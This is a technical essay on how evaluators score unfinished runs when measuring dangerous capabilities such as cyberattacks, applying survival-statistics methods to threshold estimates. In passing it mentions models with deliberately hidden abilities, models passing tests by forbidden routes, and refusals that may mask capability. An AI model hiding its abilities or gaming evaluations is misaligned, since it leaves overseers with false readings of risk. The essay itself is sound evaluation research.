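# Incomplete capability elicitation runs and the estimation of dangerous-capability thresholds

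## What an incomplete elicitation run is, and what a threshold estimate is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations, often before a model's release. They give the model a set of tasks, let it attempt each one several times, combine the results into a score, and compare the score with a level at which stronger safeguards are needed.

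Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show all it can do, which it seldom does when simply asked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous capabilities, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and building a scaffold, which is a program that takes the model through repeated rounds of work. AISI cites research in which the gains were comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

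Many attempts stop before their outcome is known. The model uses up its budget, a server crashes, or the attempt breaks off just before the step where the model would have refused to continue. No single literature covers how an evaluator should score these attempts. The evidence comes from survival statistics (the branch that deals with patients who leave a trial early), experiments that raise the budget or repeat stopped attempts, published estimates that can be recalculated under a different counting rule, models in which researchers have deliberately hidden abilities, and evaluators' own rules and reports.

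### One run, from prompt to end

A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the first prompt until the model stops or something stops it. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag".

The prompt states the model's goal and its tools, typically a command line and a Python interpreter on an isolated machine. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The software also counts tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators usually set a run's budget, the most it may use, in tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed cyber runs with a budget of 50 million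 tokens. The model was told whether each flag it submitted was correct. A correct flag ended the run, but after a wrong one the model could keep looking until it ran out of tokens.

Their suite had 71 such tasks with five runs each, so 355 runs per model. To pool them, McFadyen and colleagues gave each run $i$ a credit $s_i$ (1 if it ever succeeded, 0 if it never did) and noted $\kappa_i$, the token count at which success first came. The run's own curve is then

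$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

which is zero until the moment of success and one from then on. The average of these curves over all runs is the share of runs that had succeeded by the time they had used $t$ tokens.

AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for its evaluation software Inspect, describes limits on clock time, messages, calls to the model and money as well as tokens, and a run can have several at once. The size of the budget is a matter of judgement. In an example protocol from 2024, the research organisation METR asked for at least twice the cost of paying a human to do the task. AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends having a capable model attempt the task to confirm that the limit is sufficient. That check works only if some available model can already solve the task, which may well not be true of the tasks nearest a danger threshold.

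### How runs end

| Ending | What the evaluator learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The model can do the task at this cost | How often it would do so again |
| Wrong final answer | The model settled on a wrong answer | Whether a check or a second try would have put it right |
| Giving up | The model quit with budget left | Whether persistence would have paid |
| Refusal | The model declined at this step, in this setting | Whether it could do the task if it were willing |
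| Exhausted budget | No success up to the cap | Whether success would have come later, and at what cost |
| Technical fault | The equipment failed at this point | Everything after that point |
| Halt by the evaluator | A rule or a person judged it pointless to continue | Whether the judgement was right |
| Disqualification for cheating | The model passed by a forbidden route | Whether it could pass by a permitted one |

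A run that exhausts its budget is the simplest kind of incomplete run. Statisticians call an observation right-censored when they know only that the event had not happened by the time they stopped watching, as with a patient who is still alive when a trial closes. A run that reaches 50 million tokens without a flag is right-censored at 50 million. Unlike patients, who all die eventually, some runs would never succeed at any budget. Evaluation software tends not to distinguish censored runs from failed ones. Inspect stops a run at its limit and scores whatever is there, which AISI says nearly always means "incorrect".

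When a model gives a wrong answer or gives up, the result is less conclusive than it looks. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), one model mistook a workload of millions of items for one of 49, delivered 49 answers, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) classify giving up early as a "spurious" failure, meaning one that a small fix removes and that reveals little about underlying ability. They classify reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept as a "real" failure. METR called these categories informed guesses and had not tested them.

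Models also stop because they are stuck, and in those cases the stop is evidence about whether the run would have succeeded. This is called informative stopping, or "informative censoring" in survival statistics. It invalidates any method that treats the stopped runs as a random sample of all runs.

A refusal occurs when a model declines all or part of a task because it judges the task harmful or forbidden. In survival statistics, this is a competing event, an outcome that prevents the outcome of interest from occurring. METR's guidelines also treat ethical refusals as spurious, because a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) is likely to remove them. In Inspect, a scorer that detects a refusal can label it as such. But according to AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's no-answer label for refusals and empty replies becomes a zero when the software averages repeated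 runs. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do the task.

When equipment fails, the evaluator has to decide which runs to count in the denominator of the accuracy score. In AISI's example, four runs produce one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash, and one unreadable verdict from the grading model. By default, Inspect aborts the whole evaluation at the first crash. If the evaluator has set it to continue, Inspect excludes the last two runs and accuracy is 1/2. If the crash came while the model was working and the evaluator chooses to score the partial result as incorrect, accuracy is 1/3. AISI warns in *Handling Errors* that repeating crashed runs gives tasks that tend to trigger the crash more attempts than other tasks.

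Evaluators also stop runs by rule. In their non-cyber experiments, McFadyen and colleagues had a second model end a run after three or more consecutive submissions that meant the same thing. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) stops a run once success has become impossible within its limit on tool calls. This loses no information about what the model can do within that limit, but it leaves larger limits untested. Disqualification for cheating, by contrast, removes runs that had passed. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should therefore have specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotation of an existing solution, before they exclude a high-scoring task as memorised.

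### Success still rising, or refusal still to come

A stopped run can hide two different things. One is a success that more effort would have produced. Evaluators look for this in the pooled curve. If the curve is still climbing at the cap, some of the stopped runs would probably have succeeded with a larger budget. Saturation is the point beyond which more effort of a given kind no longer raises measured success. As a working convention, McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if it grew by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget. With 355 runs, a curve counts as still rising if at least two runs first succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens, so a single run can change the classification. The curves for all ten models they examined on the capture-the-flag suite were still rising.

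A flat curve shows only that more of the kind of effort on its horizontal axis did not improve performance. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) treats a curve that levels off below full success as a sign that more budget will not solve the remaining tasks, which is fair if nothing else limited the runs. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on turns or a timeout can produce the same shape. Their own curve cannot fall, because a run that has succeeded still counts as a success at larger budgets. When *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made models keep working until each budget was used up, accuracy often levelled off and sometimes dropped.

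An incomplete run can also hide a refusal. In The Last Ones, a corporate network simulated by AISI, a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model tested with its safeguards on might work through the early steps, because they resemble routine administration, and refuse at the first plainly destructive one. If the budget runs out at step ten, before the model reaches that point, the log will contain ten steps of progress and no refusal. An evaluator who extrapolates from that progress will predict successes that would never have happened, and one who infers that the model is willing to carry out the attack will also be wrong. A larger budget would reveal the refusal but leave the later steps untested. To test those, the evaluator needs a version of the model that does not refuse.

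*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint testing exercise by government institutes from several countries. The testers counted outright refusal of a malicious task as a pass and even partial execution as a fail. They marked a run "NA" when a technical failure made it impossible to judge whether the model would have gone on to behave safely or harmfully. Their formula for the pass rate divides by the total number of tasks, so an NA run lowers the rate as much as a harmful run does.

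### Incomplete campaigns

An elicitation campaign consists of all the runs for one evaluation and all the improvements made to prompts, tools and training along the way. A campaign can be incomplete even when every run finishes, if nobody tried the prompt or tool that would have drawn out more of the model's capability.

One of the models that Seah and colleagues tested on cyber tasks often hit its token limit, but giving it more tokens did not help. In 55.3% of its runs, consecutive steps of reasoning were nearly identical, and the testers concluded that the model was using its tokens unproductively. Two more structured prompts lowered its scores. These results don't show what fine-tuning or a scaffold that breaks such loops would do.

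Under METR's guidelines, evaluators may end a campaign once they have fixed every spurious failure and addressed either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing as they fix the others, the top five. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. That declaration is only as reliable as their search for improvements, and nobody can tell from a run log how hard they searched.

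### Two kinds of threshold, two kinds of bound

A policy threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards apply. A threshold estimate is the measured quantity that evaluators compare with it. METR's 2024 protocol shows how far apart they can be. It sorts tasks into seven levels, where level $k$ holds tasks that take a human between $4^k$ and $4^{k+1}$ minutes, averages the model's success rate within each level, adds the averages to get $L$, and converts the sum into hours:

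$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, so $L$ is about 3.3 and $H$ is about 1.7 hours. Suppose the 0.1, on tasks that take a person roughly a day, came from a tight budget and would have been 0.4 with a larger one. The same model's $H$ would then be about 2.6 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks that take humans longer also need more tokens, so a fixed budget is most likely to cut off the longest tasks. The time horizon is a more recent estimate of the same family. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability.

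Counting capped runs as failures can understate what a model can do, as a smaller example shows. Say a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model solves a certain task in at least half its runs. The evaluators make ten runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, two end in a wrong final answer, and five hit the cap. The score is 30%, apparently well below the threshold. But with enough tokens, the same ten runs could have scored anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how the five stopped runs ended. If the evaluators double the cap and two of those five find the answer, the score is 50% and the developer has to introduce the safeguards it promised.

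The 30% was a lower bound, which is enough to show that a model is above a threshold. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the other seven attempts could not change the fact that it was able to do so. Showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound, which we can't get from a score on a curve that is still rising.

A confidence interval that covers only chance variation does not account for unfinished runs. Under METR's protocol, evaluators who want to claim that a model is below a threshold must repeat the tasks until the whole 95% interval lies under it, or else treat the model as above it. This is a sound rule for chance variation, but in the example, a thousand runs at the same cap would give a narrow interval around 30% with about five hundred runs still unfinished. The 80% ceiling, which counts every unfinished run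 as a success, applies only to the prompts and tools used in those runs. Evaluators following METR's protocol therefore adjust the measured score for elicitation that others might still do before comparing it with the threshold.

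## Why elicitation effort is not a fixed dose

An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with more elicitation effort will naturally plot success against effort and extrapolate the curve. The plot resembles a pharmacologist's dose-response curve, but it is usually based on very different data.

### The experiment behind a dose-response curve

In the standard experiment, researchers divide patients at random into groups and give each group a fixed dose of a drug. FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), a guideline written for American, European and Japanese drug regulators, recommends three or more dose levels, one of which may be zero. The researchers record the share of each group that responds and fit a curve through the shares. A common choice is

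$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + (\mathrm{ED}_{50}/d)^{h}},$$

where $d$ is the dose, $h$ sets the steepness, and $\mathrm{ED}_{50}$ is the dose at which half the patients respond. If $\mathrm{ED}_{50}$ is 20 mg and $h$ is 2, then 20% respond at 10 mg and 80% at 40 mg. (METR's time horizon comes from a similar S-shaped curve, with task length in place of the dose.)

This curve shows the drug's effect because the experiment met three conditions. The researchers chose each dose before they saw any response, and a milligram is the same quantity for every patient. They also assigned doses at random, so the patients on 40 mg were on average no sicker than the patients on 10 mg. Elicitation effort usually meets none of these conditions.

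### Budget offered and tokens consumed

The budget is the closest thing to a dose, because the evaluator sets it. The tokens a run consumes are an outcome of the run, just as success is. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed a web-research agent 10, 30 or 100 searches per question, and it made an average of 7.9, 13.8 and 14.2 searches, respectively. Raising the budget from 30 to 100 added only 0.4 searches on average, because the agent usually stopped after concluding that it had an answer or was stuck.

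Token use also depends on whether the run succeeds. A correct answer often ends a run early, so even on the same task, the runs that use the most tokens tend to be failures. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had open models repair faulty Python programs. With no budget beyond a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, the main model failed in about 144 of 544 runs, and 136 runs hit the limit.

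Differences between tasks make this worse. Suppose an evaluator runs an easy task and a hard one many times each under a cap of 10 million tokens, then repeats everything with a cap of 20 million. These are invented results:

| Task | Tokens a typical run uses (10M cap) | Success with 10M cap | Success with 20M cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1M | 90% | 92% |
| Hard | 10M | 10% | 18% |

The larger cap helped on both tasks, but effort looks harmful if the evaluator plots success against tokens consumed in the first round, because success falls from 90% at 1 million tokens to 10% at 10 million. Task difficulty confounds this comparison, since harder tasks use more tokens and have lower success rates.

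In one respect, tokens consumed are more like the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood than like its dose. Two patients on the same dose can end up with different concentrations, and the FDA warns that disease severity may distort any comparison of patients by concentration.

### What counts as a unit of effort

Evaluators count tokens in different ways. Each time an agent takes a step, the model re-reads the earlier conversation, mostly from a cache, a stored copy that takes little compute to read. *Agent in a Bottle* counts a cached token as a tenth of a token and an output token as two. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) counts every token in full. A step that re-reads 100,000 cached tokens and writes 1,000 counts as 12,000 tokens under the first method and 101,000 under the second.

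Models also differ in how much they can do with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many output tokens models needed for capture-the-flag tasks that they solved at least twice. Their regression implies that the newest model needed about a quarter as many as the oldest on a task of average difficulty. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, it needed about 40% as many. They found no clear change on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, so no single ratio for converting one model's tokens into another's applies to all tasks.

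Results also depend on how a fixed number of tokens is divided between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt of 5 million tokens with ten attempts of half a million each. The average success rate was 41.7% with the single attempt and 60.6% with ten, counting any success among the ten. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts. Letting models submit further answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right.

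Splitting a token budget across a few parallel sessions can work better than using one long session or many short ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues gave agents 100 million tokens for a shape-packing puzzle and rated the solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. Three parallel sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones, which implies they would beat the single session about 82% of the time and the ten sessions about 89% of the time.

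Tools, fine-tuning and researchers' time are even harder to express in tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave their search agent a display of its remaining budget, with some advice on how to use it. With a limit of 10 searches, the agent then reached 12.8% accuracy, about the same as the 12.6% it reached without the display at a limit of 100.

More effort can also lower performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so the solve rate dropped when the researchers scored the last answer instead of the best one. Some drugs also work less well at high doses, so this alone wouldn't invalidate the analogy. But a curve that rises and then falls may cross the 50% line twice or never reach it, and in either case there is no single $\mathrm{ED}_{50}$.

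### Effort that follows results

Evaluators rarely plan all of their elicitation effort in advance. In line with METR's guidelines, they repair failures as they find them, so a model that does well from the start gets little extra work, while a struggling model gets new prompts, better tools and perhaps fine-tuning.

In drug trials that use "optional titration", doctors raise each patient's dose until the patient responds well or suffers side effects. The FDA warns that a simple comparison of patients by final dose often produces a misleading curve that rises and then falls, because only the patients who respond poorly reach the highest doses. A plot of performance against effort would have the same defect for many elicitation campaigns, because the models and tasks that received the most effort would be the ones that had resisted elicitation.

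Giving every patient the same rising series of doses avoids that selection, but patients on the highest dose have then also been in treatment longest. Similarly, the last round of an elicitation campaign often has both the largest budget and the best prompts, so if the score goes up, the evaluator can't tell which caused it.

### Cutting long runs at a smaller budget

Running every task at several budgets is expensive, so evaluators often run each task only with a large budget and use the record of that run to work out the results for smaller budgets. McFadyen and colleagues produced their curves this way. The comparison of one long attempt with ten short ones also relies on this shortcut, since each "short attempt" is the start of a longer run.

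Let $Y(b)$ be 1 if a run succeeds under a cap of $b$ tokens, and let $\kappa_B$ be the point at which success first comes in a run with a larger cap $B$. The shortcut assumes that

$$\Pr[Y(b)=1] = \Pr[\kappa_B \le b].$$

This holds if the agent would have behaved the same over its first $b$ tokens under either cap and the evaluator scores both cases by the same rule. The first condition is met when the agent has no information about its budget and nothing in the scaffold depends on that budget.

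Many agents have that information. In *Agent in a Bottle*, an agent could look up its remaining tokens at any time, and its score depended on a file of answers it had to write before the budget ran out. Of the 21 runs that hit the cap, eight had not delivered the file as required. An agent with a stated budget of 5 million tokens may sensibly use the first 2 million to explore. Cutting its record at that point would yield no answers, though the same agent with a stated budget of 2 million might have written rough ones in time.

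Nabi and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters. They tested three prompts under the same enforced cap, which allowed about two repair attempts. The model repaired 57.9% of the programs when the prompt stated the budget, 60.7% when it instead contained an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and 53.5% when it had no extra sentence. The difference between stating the budget and including the irrelevant sentence was −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. For this model and these short tasks, knowing the budget would therefore do little to invalidate the shortcut. The 7.2-point gain from an irrelevant sentence is more worrying, because it means that a cut record can mislead if the two prompts differ in any way.

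The search agents of Liu, Wang and colleagues seem to have responded more strongly to their budget display. At a limit of 10 searches, the display raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, and the agent opened nearly twice as many web pages. However, the display also included advice, and the comparison had no control with irrelevant text, so knowledge of the budget may not explain the whole effect.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how it will react to its budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five frontier agents to predict how much budget they still needed, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget. They also found that training improved agents' ability to stop early on hopeless attempts. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes training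 agents to fit their work to whatever budget they receive. The better such training works, the less reliably a long run cut short will show what an agent can do on a small budget. The estimate will be too low if the agent works faster on a small budget, and too high if it gives up sooner.

In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the software blocked any call that might exceed the cap and discarded any program that arrived after the cap. An evaluator cutting a longer record would also have to apply both rules to it. Liu, Mang and colleagues resumed the session when an agent quit before 100 million tokens. Their curves therefore describe agents that are made to continue, which may suit a study of determined misuse but does not show how an agent performs when it can stop on its own.

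Evaluators can test the shortcut by running a sample of tasks under the smaller cap and comparing the results with the truncated records. They cannot run this check for budgets larger than any they have tried.

### Patients still under observation

One of drug researchers' methods for incomplete observations looks like a good fit for capped runs. In an early cancer trial, researchers often want to find the highest dose with an acceptable rate of serious side effects. Under the continual reassessment method, they update a curve of toxicity against dose as patients' results come in, and use it to choose the next patient's dose. Before choosing, they have to wait until every current patient has completed the observation period. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TiTE-CRM)* notes that this is not always feasible, especially in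 radiotherapy, where the period can be very long.

In 2000, Cheung and Chappell proposed the time-to-event version, which includes patients who are still under observation but gives them less weight. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* sets out the model. If $F(d_i,\beta)$ is the probability of toxicity at patient $i$'s dose, $w_i$ is the patient's weight, and $y_i$ is 1 if toxicity has occurred and 0 otherwise, the likelihood is

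$$L(\beta)=\prod_i \bigl[w_i F(d_i,\beta)\bigr]^{y_i}\,\bigl[1-w_i F(d_i,\beta)\bigr]^{1-y_i}.$$

In the simplest scheme, which *GUIP1* uses, a patient who has had a toxic reaction gets a weight of 1, and a patient who hasn't gets a weight equal to the share of the observation period they have completed. At a dose with a 30% risk of toxicity, a patient who completes the period safely contributes a factor of 0.70, one who is halfway through without a reaction contributes 0.85, and one who has just enrolled contributes 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

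These weights are correct if toxicity is equally likely at any time in the period. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* found that 33 of 61 published trials made this assumption, and that toxic reactions were too rare to show whether it held. Other trials base their weights on medical knowledge. In a head and neck cancer trial, *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* gives a patient 60% of full weight after 8 weeks of the 52-week period and 80% after 12. Weighting by the fraction of the period completed would have given 15% and 23%.

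The same method applies to elicitation, with tokens in place of weeks and success in place of toxicity. Of the ten runs capped at 10 million tokens in the earlier example, three succeeded, two gave a wrong final answer and five hit the cap. To estimate the success rate $p$ under a cap of 20 million, we treat the wrong answers as final. The likelihood is then $p^3(1-p)^2(1-wp)^5$, where $w$ is the share of successes that come within the first 10 million tokens. The best estimate of $p$ is 54% with $w=0.2$, 44% with $w=0.5$ and 35% with $w=0.8$. The threshold in that example was 50%, so whether the estimate crosses it depends on the choice of $w$.

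The basic idea carries over to evaluations, where a capped run is weaker evidence of inability than a completed failure. A cap fixed in advance, like recent enrolment, is unrelated to how well the run or the patient was doing. Evaluators also have an advantage, because their logs contain the exact point of every success. But those successes all lie below the cap, and $w$ depends on how many would come after it. A trial can eventually observe some patients for the full period, but if nobody has run the task to 20 million tokens, the evaluator has to take $w$ from other tasks or models, which may need fewer tokens.

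Other assumptions fail more clearly. The method does not allow for informative stopping, which is common in elicitation. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues report that 31.0% of runs with feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 0.3% because it ran out of tokens. Weighting the repetitive runs by tokens used would treat them as promising attempts cut short. The likelihood also has no term for a refusal, after which more tokens might never produce a success.

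Dose and time are separate in a drug trial, where patients who have finished treatment can be observed for another month without receiving more of the drug. In an elicitation run, tokens measure both observation time and elicitation effort, so a longer observation is also a larger dose. The timing of a success matters too, because many more people could achieve one that takes 100,000 tokens than one that takes 9 million. *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity* points out that early and late toxic reactions contribute the same information under this weighting.

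### Setting budgets in advance

The analogy with a drug trial works best when evaluators choose several caps before they start, run the same tasks with the same prompts under each cap, and compare results by the cap offered rather than by how much each run used. Nabi and colleagues did this with 136 tasks and four runs per task in each group. Success fell from 73.5% without an enforced cap to 53.5% with one. The groups otherwise had the same set-up, so the cap explains the 20-point drop.

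Evaluators can test several doses on the same subject more easily than doctors can. When a patient takes several doses in turn, the effects of one may carry over to the next, but a model normally starts each run with no memory of the last, so it can attempt the same task at every budget. The FDA's advice to test a wide range of doses applies unchanged, because researchers too often find at the end of a trial that every dose was on the flat part of the curve or that none was high enough.

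An evaluator could then report an $\mathrm{ED}_{50}$ for the budget, the cap at which half of all runs succeed, given this model, these tasks and these tools. But this figure depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. In the invented example with an easy and a hard task, average success at the 10-million-token cap is exactly 50%, although the model nearly always solves one task and nearly always fails the other. Adding a second easy task to the suite would lower the $\mathrm{ED}_{50}$ without any change in what the model can do.

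## How each pooling rule changes the estimate

A pooling rule determines how incomplete runs enter the combined estimate. Ten runs are enough to show how much depends on it.

Suppose a model attempts one task ten times, with a budget of 10 million tokens per run. Three runs succeed, at 2, 4 and 7 million tokens. Four stop early without success, at 1, 3, 3 and 5 million. The remaining three use all 10 million tokens without success. The policy threshold is again success in at least half the runs, here within 10 million tokens.

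The three runs that reached the cap count as failures at a budget of 10 million but are right-censored at 20 million. The uncertainty at 10 million comes from the four runs that stopped early, since any of them might have found the answer if it had continued to the cap.

### Counting, excluding and bounding

Let $s$ be the number of successes, $c$ the number of early stops, $m$ the number of runs that used the whole budget without success, and $n = s + c + m$ the total. The simplest rule counts every early stop as a failure:

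$$\hat p = \frac{s}{n} = \frac{3}{10} = 30\%.$$

Counting the four stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which is correct if none of them would have gone on to succeed. If the agent ended those runs itself, 30% also correctly describes how often it succeeds when left alone, because its tendency to quit is part of the behaviour under test. If server crashes ended them, 30% is too low unless all four would have failed anyway.

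A second rule excludes the early stops:

$$\hat p = \frac{s}{s+m} = \frac{3}{6} = 50\%.$$

The model meets the threshold if the four stopped runs are excluded. Medical statisticians call this approach a complete-case analysis. According to *Using observational study data as an external control group*, it assumes that patients with complete data are exchangeable with patients whose data are missing. Here, the stopped runs would need to have had the same chance of success as the other six.

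That assumption can fail even when runs stop purely by accident, because a run that would succeed at 2 million tokens only has to avoid crashing until then, while one that never succeeds has to last all 10 million. For example, if there were no crashes, half of 100 runs might succeed at exactly 2 million tokens and the other half never succeed. If a tenth of the runs still going crash in every million tokens, about 40 of the first 50 succeed before crashing, but only about 17 of the other 50 reach the cap. The success rate among completed runs is then 70%, although the true rate is 50%.

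Excluding all seven unsolved runs gives 3/3, or 100%. Few evaluators would do this on purpose, but it can happen by accident if a script drops every run without a submitted answer and the agent submits only when it has found the flag. Under this rule, any model that succeeds at least once scores 100%.

An evaluator can also decline to guess and report bounds:

$$\frac{s}{n} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{s+c}{n}, \qquad\text{here } 30\% \le p \le 70\%.$$

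The upper bound counts every stopped run as a success, as in the earlier range of 30% to 80%. The bounds require no assumption about why the runs stopped, and the gap between the bounds equals the share of runs that stopped early.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator, step by step

A run that stopped at 5 million tokens did not succeed in its first 5 million, and an estimate can use that fact without assuming anything definite about the rest. Kaplan and Meier worked out how to do this in a paper that *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* cites by its apt title, *Nonparametric Estimation From Incomplete Observations*. As Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain, the method divides the time axis at each event, estimates the chance of getting past that event among the patients still under observation, and multiplies these chances together:

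$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

In a trial, $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated share of patients still alive at time $t$. For elicitation runs, it is the estimated share that have not yet succeeded after $t$ tokens. The $t_j$ are the token counts at which successes occur, $d_j$ is the number of successes at $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number of runs still going just before $t_j$. The estimated success rate is $1-\hat S(t)$.

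| Tokens | What happens | Runs going just before | Multiply by | Share not yet successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | One run stops | 10 | – | 100% |
| 2M | One success | 9 | 8/9 | 88.9% |
| 3M | Two runs stop | 8 | – | 88.9% |
| 4M | One success | 6 | 5/6 | 74.1% |
| 5M | One run stops | 5 | – | 74.1% |
| 7M | One success | 4 | 3/4 | 55.6% |
| 10M | Three runs reach the cap | 3 | – | 55.6% |

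The estimated success rate is 100% − 55.6% = 44.4%, which is below the threshold.

Weighting the runs gives the same number. Each run starts with a weight of one tenth, and whenever a run stops early, the runs still going share its weight equally. The success at 2 million tokens then contributes 11.1 percentage points, the one at 4 million 14.8 and the one at 7 million 18.5. The last success counts most, although only four runs were still going when it happened.

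In effect, the estimator adds 1.44 successes for the four stopped runs. It assigns a 44.4% chance of success by 10 million tokens to the run that stopped at 1 million, 37.5% to each of the two that stopped at 3 million, and 25% to the one that stopped at 5 million. These are the chances for a run that was still going at the same point. The 44.4% estimate is therefore correct if stopped runs had the same prospects as the runs that continued.

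With only ten runs, the estimate is very uncertain. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 20 percentage points. More runs would shrink that error but would not change the gaps between the rules' estimates.

| Rule | Estimate | Correct if | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count early stops as failures | 30% | No stopped run would have succeeded | Below |
| Exclude early stops | 50% | Stopped runs would have succeeded as often as the completed runs did | Reached |
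| Exclude all unsolved runs | 100% | Every unsolved run would have succeeded | Reached |
| Kaplan–Meier | 44.4% | At each point, stopped runs had the same prospects as those still going | Below |
| Bounds | 30% to 70% | No assumption about the stops | Undecided |

The model would reach 50% if at least two of the four stopped runs would have succeeded if allowed to finish. An evaluator who reports "below the threshold" implicitly claims that at most one would have.

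The flat part of the curve after 7 million tokens also deserves caution because it depends on three runs. Some statistical models use such a plateau to estimate the share of patients who will never have the event, and an evaluator might want to do the same for the share of runs that would fail at any budget. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, warn that the data in the tail of a survival curve may be too sparse and unreliable for this.

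Researchers already use the Kaplan–Meier estimator on language-model agents, though in an easier setting. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials of a game modelled on the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They treated agents that never took the small reward as censored at step 20. Since those agents all reached the final step, the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the whole game is the share that waited. The choice of pooling rule starts to matter when runs drop out at different points.

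### When the model refuses

Suppose the log shows that the two runs that stopped at 3 million tokens ended in refusals, while random server faults ended the ones at 1 and 5 million. The Kaplan–Meier calculation treats all four alike. But only the server faults censor runs, because they prevent the evaluator from seeing what would have happened next. A refusal is an observed outcome, which makes it a competing event.

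The Aalen–Johansen estimator extends the Kaplan–Meier method to competing events. It adds up the successes as they occur, and scales each one by the share of runs that have so far neither succeeded nor refused:

$$\hat F_{\text{success}}(t)=\sum_{t_j\le t}\hat S(t_j^-)\,\frac{d_j}{n_j}.$$

Here $\hat S(t_j^-)$ is that share just before $t_j$, and $d_j$ still counts only successes. At 2 million tokens, one of nine runs succeeds, which contributes 11.1% and leaves 88.9%. At 3 million, two of the remaining eight refuse, so the share falls to 66.7%. At 4 million, one of the remaining six succeeds, which contributes 66.7%/6, or 11.1%, and leaves 55.6%. At 7 million, one of the remaining four succeeds, which contributes 55.6%/4, or 13.9%. By 10 million tokens, the estimates are 36.1% for success, 22.2% for refusal and 41.7% for neither.

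The estimates of 36.1% and 44.4% differ because the two methods estimate different things. According to *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, the Aalen–Johansen method estimates the share of patients who will experience the event given that other events can prevent it, while the Kaplan–Meier method estimates the risk "as if nothing else could happen before". So 36.1% is the estimate for the model as deployed, with its refusals, when no server fault interrupts it. The 44.4% is meant to describe a hypothetical model that doesn't refuse, which matters if an attacker might remove the safeguards.

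That second reading holds only if refusing is unrelated to ability. The estimator gives each refused run a 37.5% chance of success, the same as any other run that was still unsolved at 3 million tokens. If the model tends to refuse when its exploit is about to work, both refused runs might otherwise have succeeded, which would put the rate without refusals at 50% or higher. If it tends to cite its policies when it is stuck, the rate would be closer to 30%. The ten logs are consistent with either explanation. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence assumption "untestable and unjustifiable" for the same reason, since once a patient has died of one cause, nobody can observe when another cause would have killed them. Unlike oncologists, evaluators can sometimes remove the competing cause by testing a version of the model with its safeguards off.

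The evaluator also has to decide which stops count as competing events. If the two other runs ended because the agent gave up, and the evaluator counts giving up as a competing event too, no censored runs remain. The Aalen–Johansen estimate then falls to exactly 30%, the same as when every stop counts as a failure.

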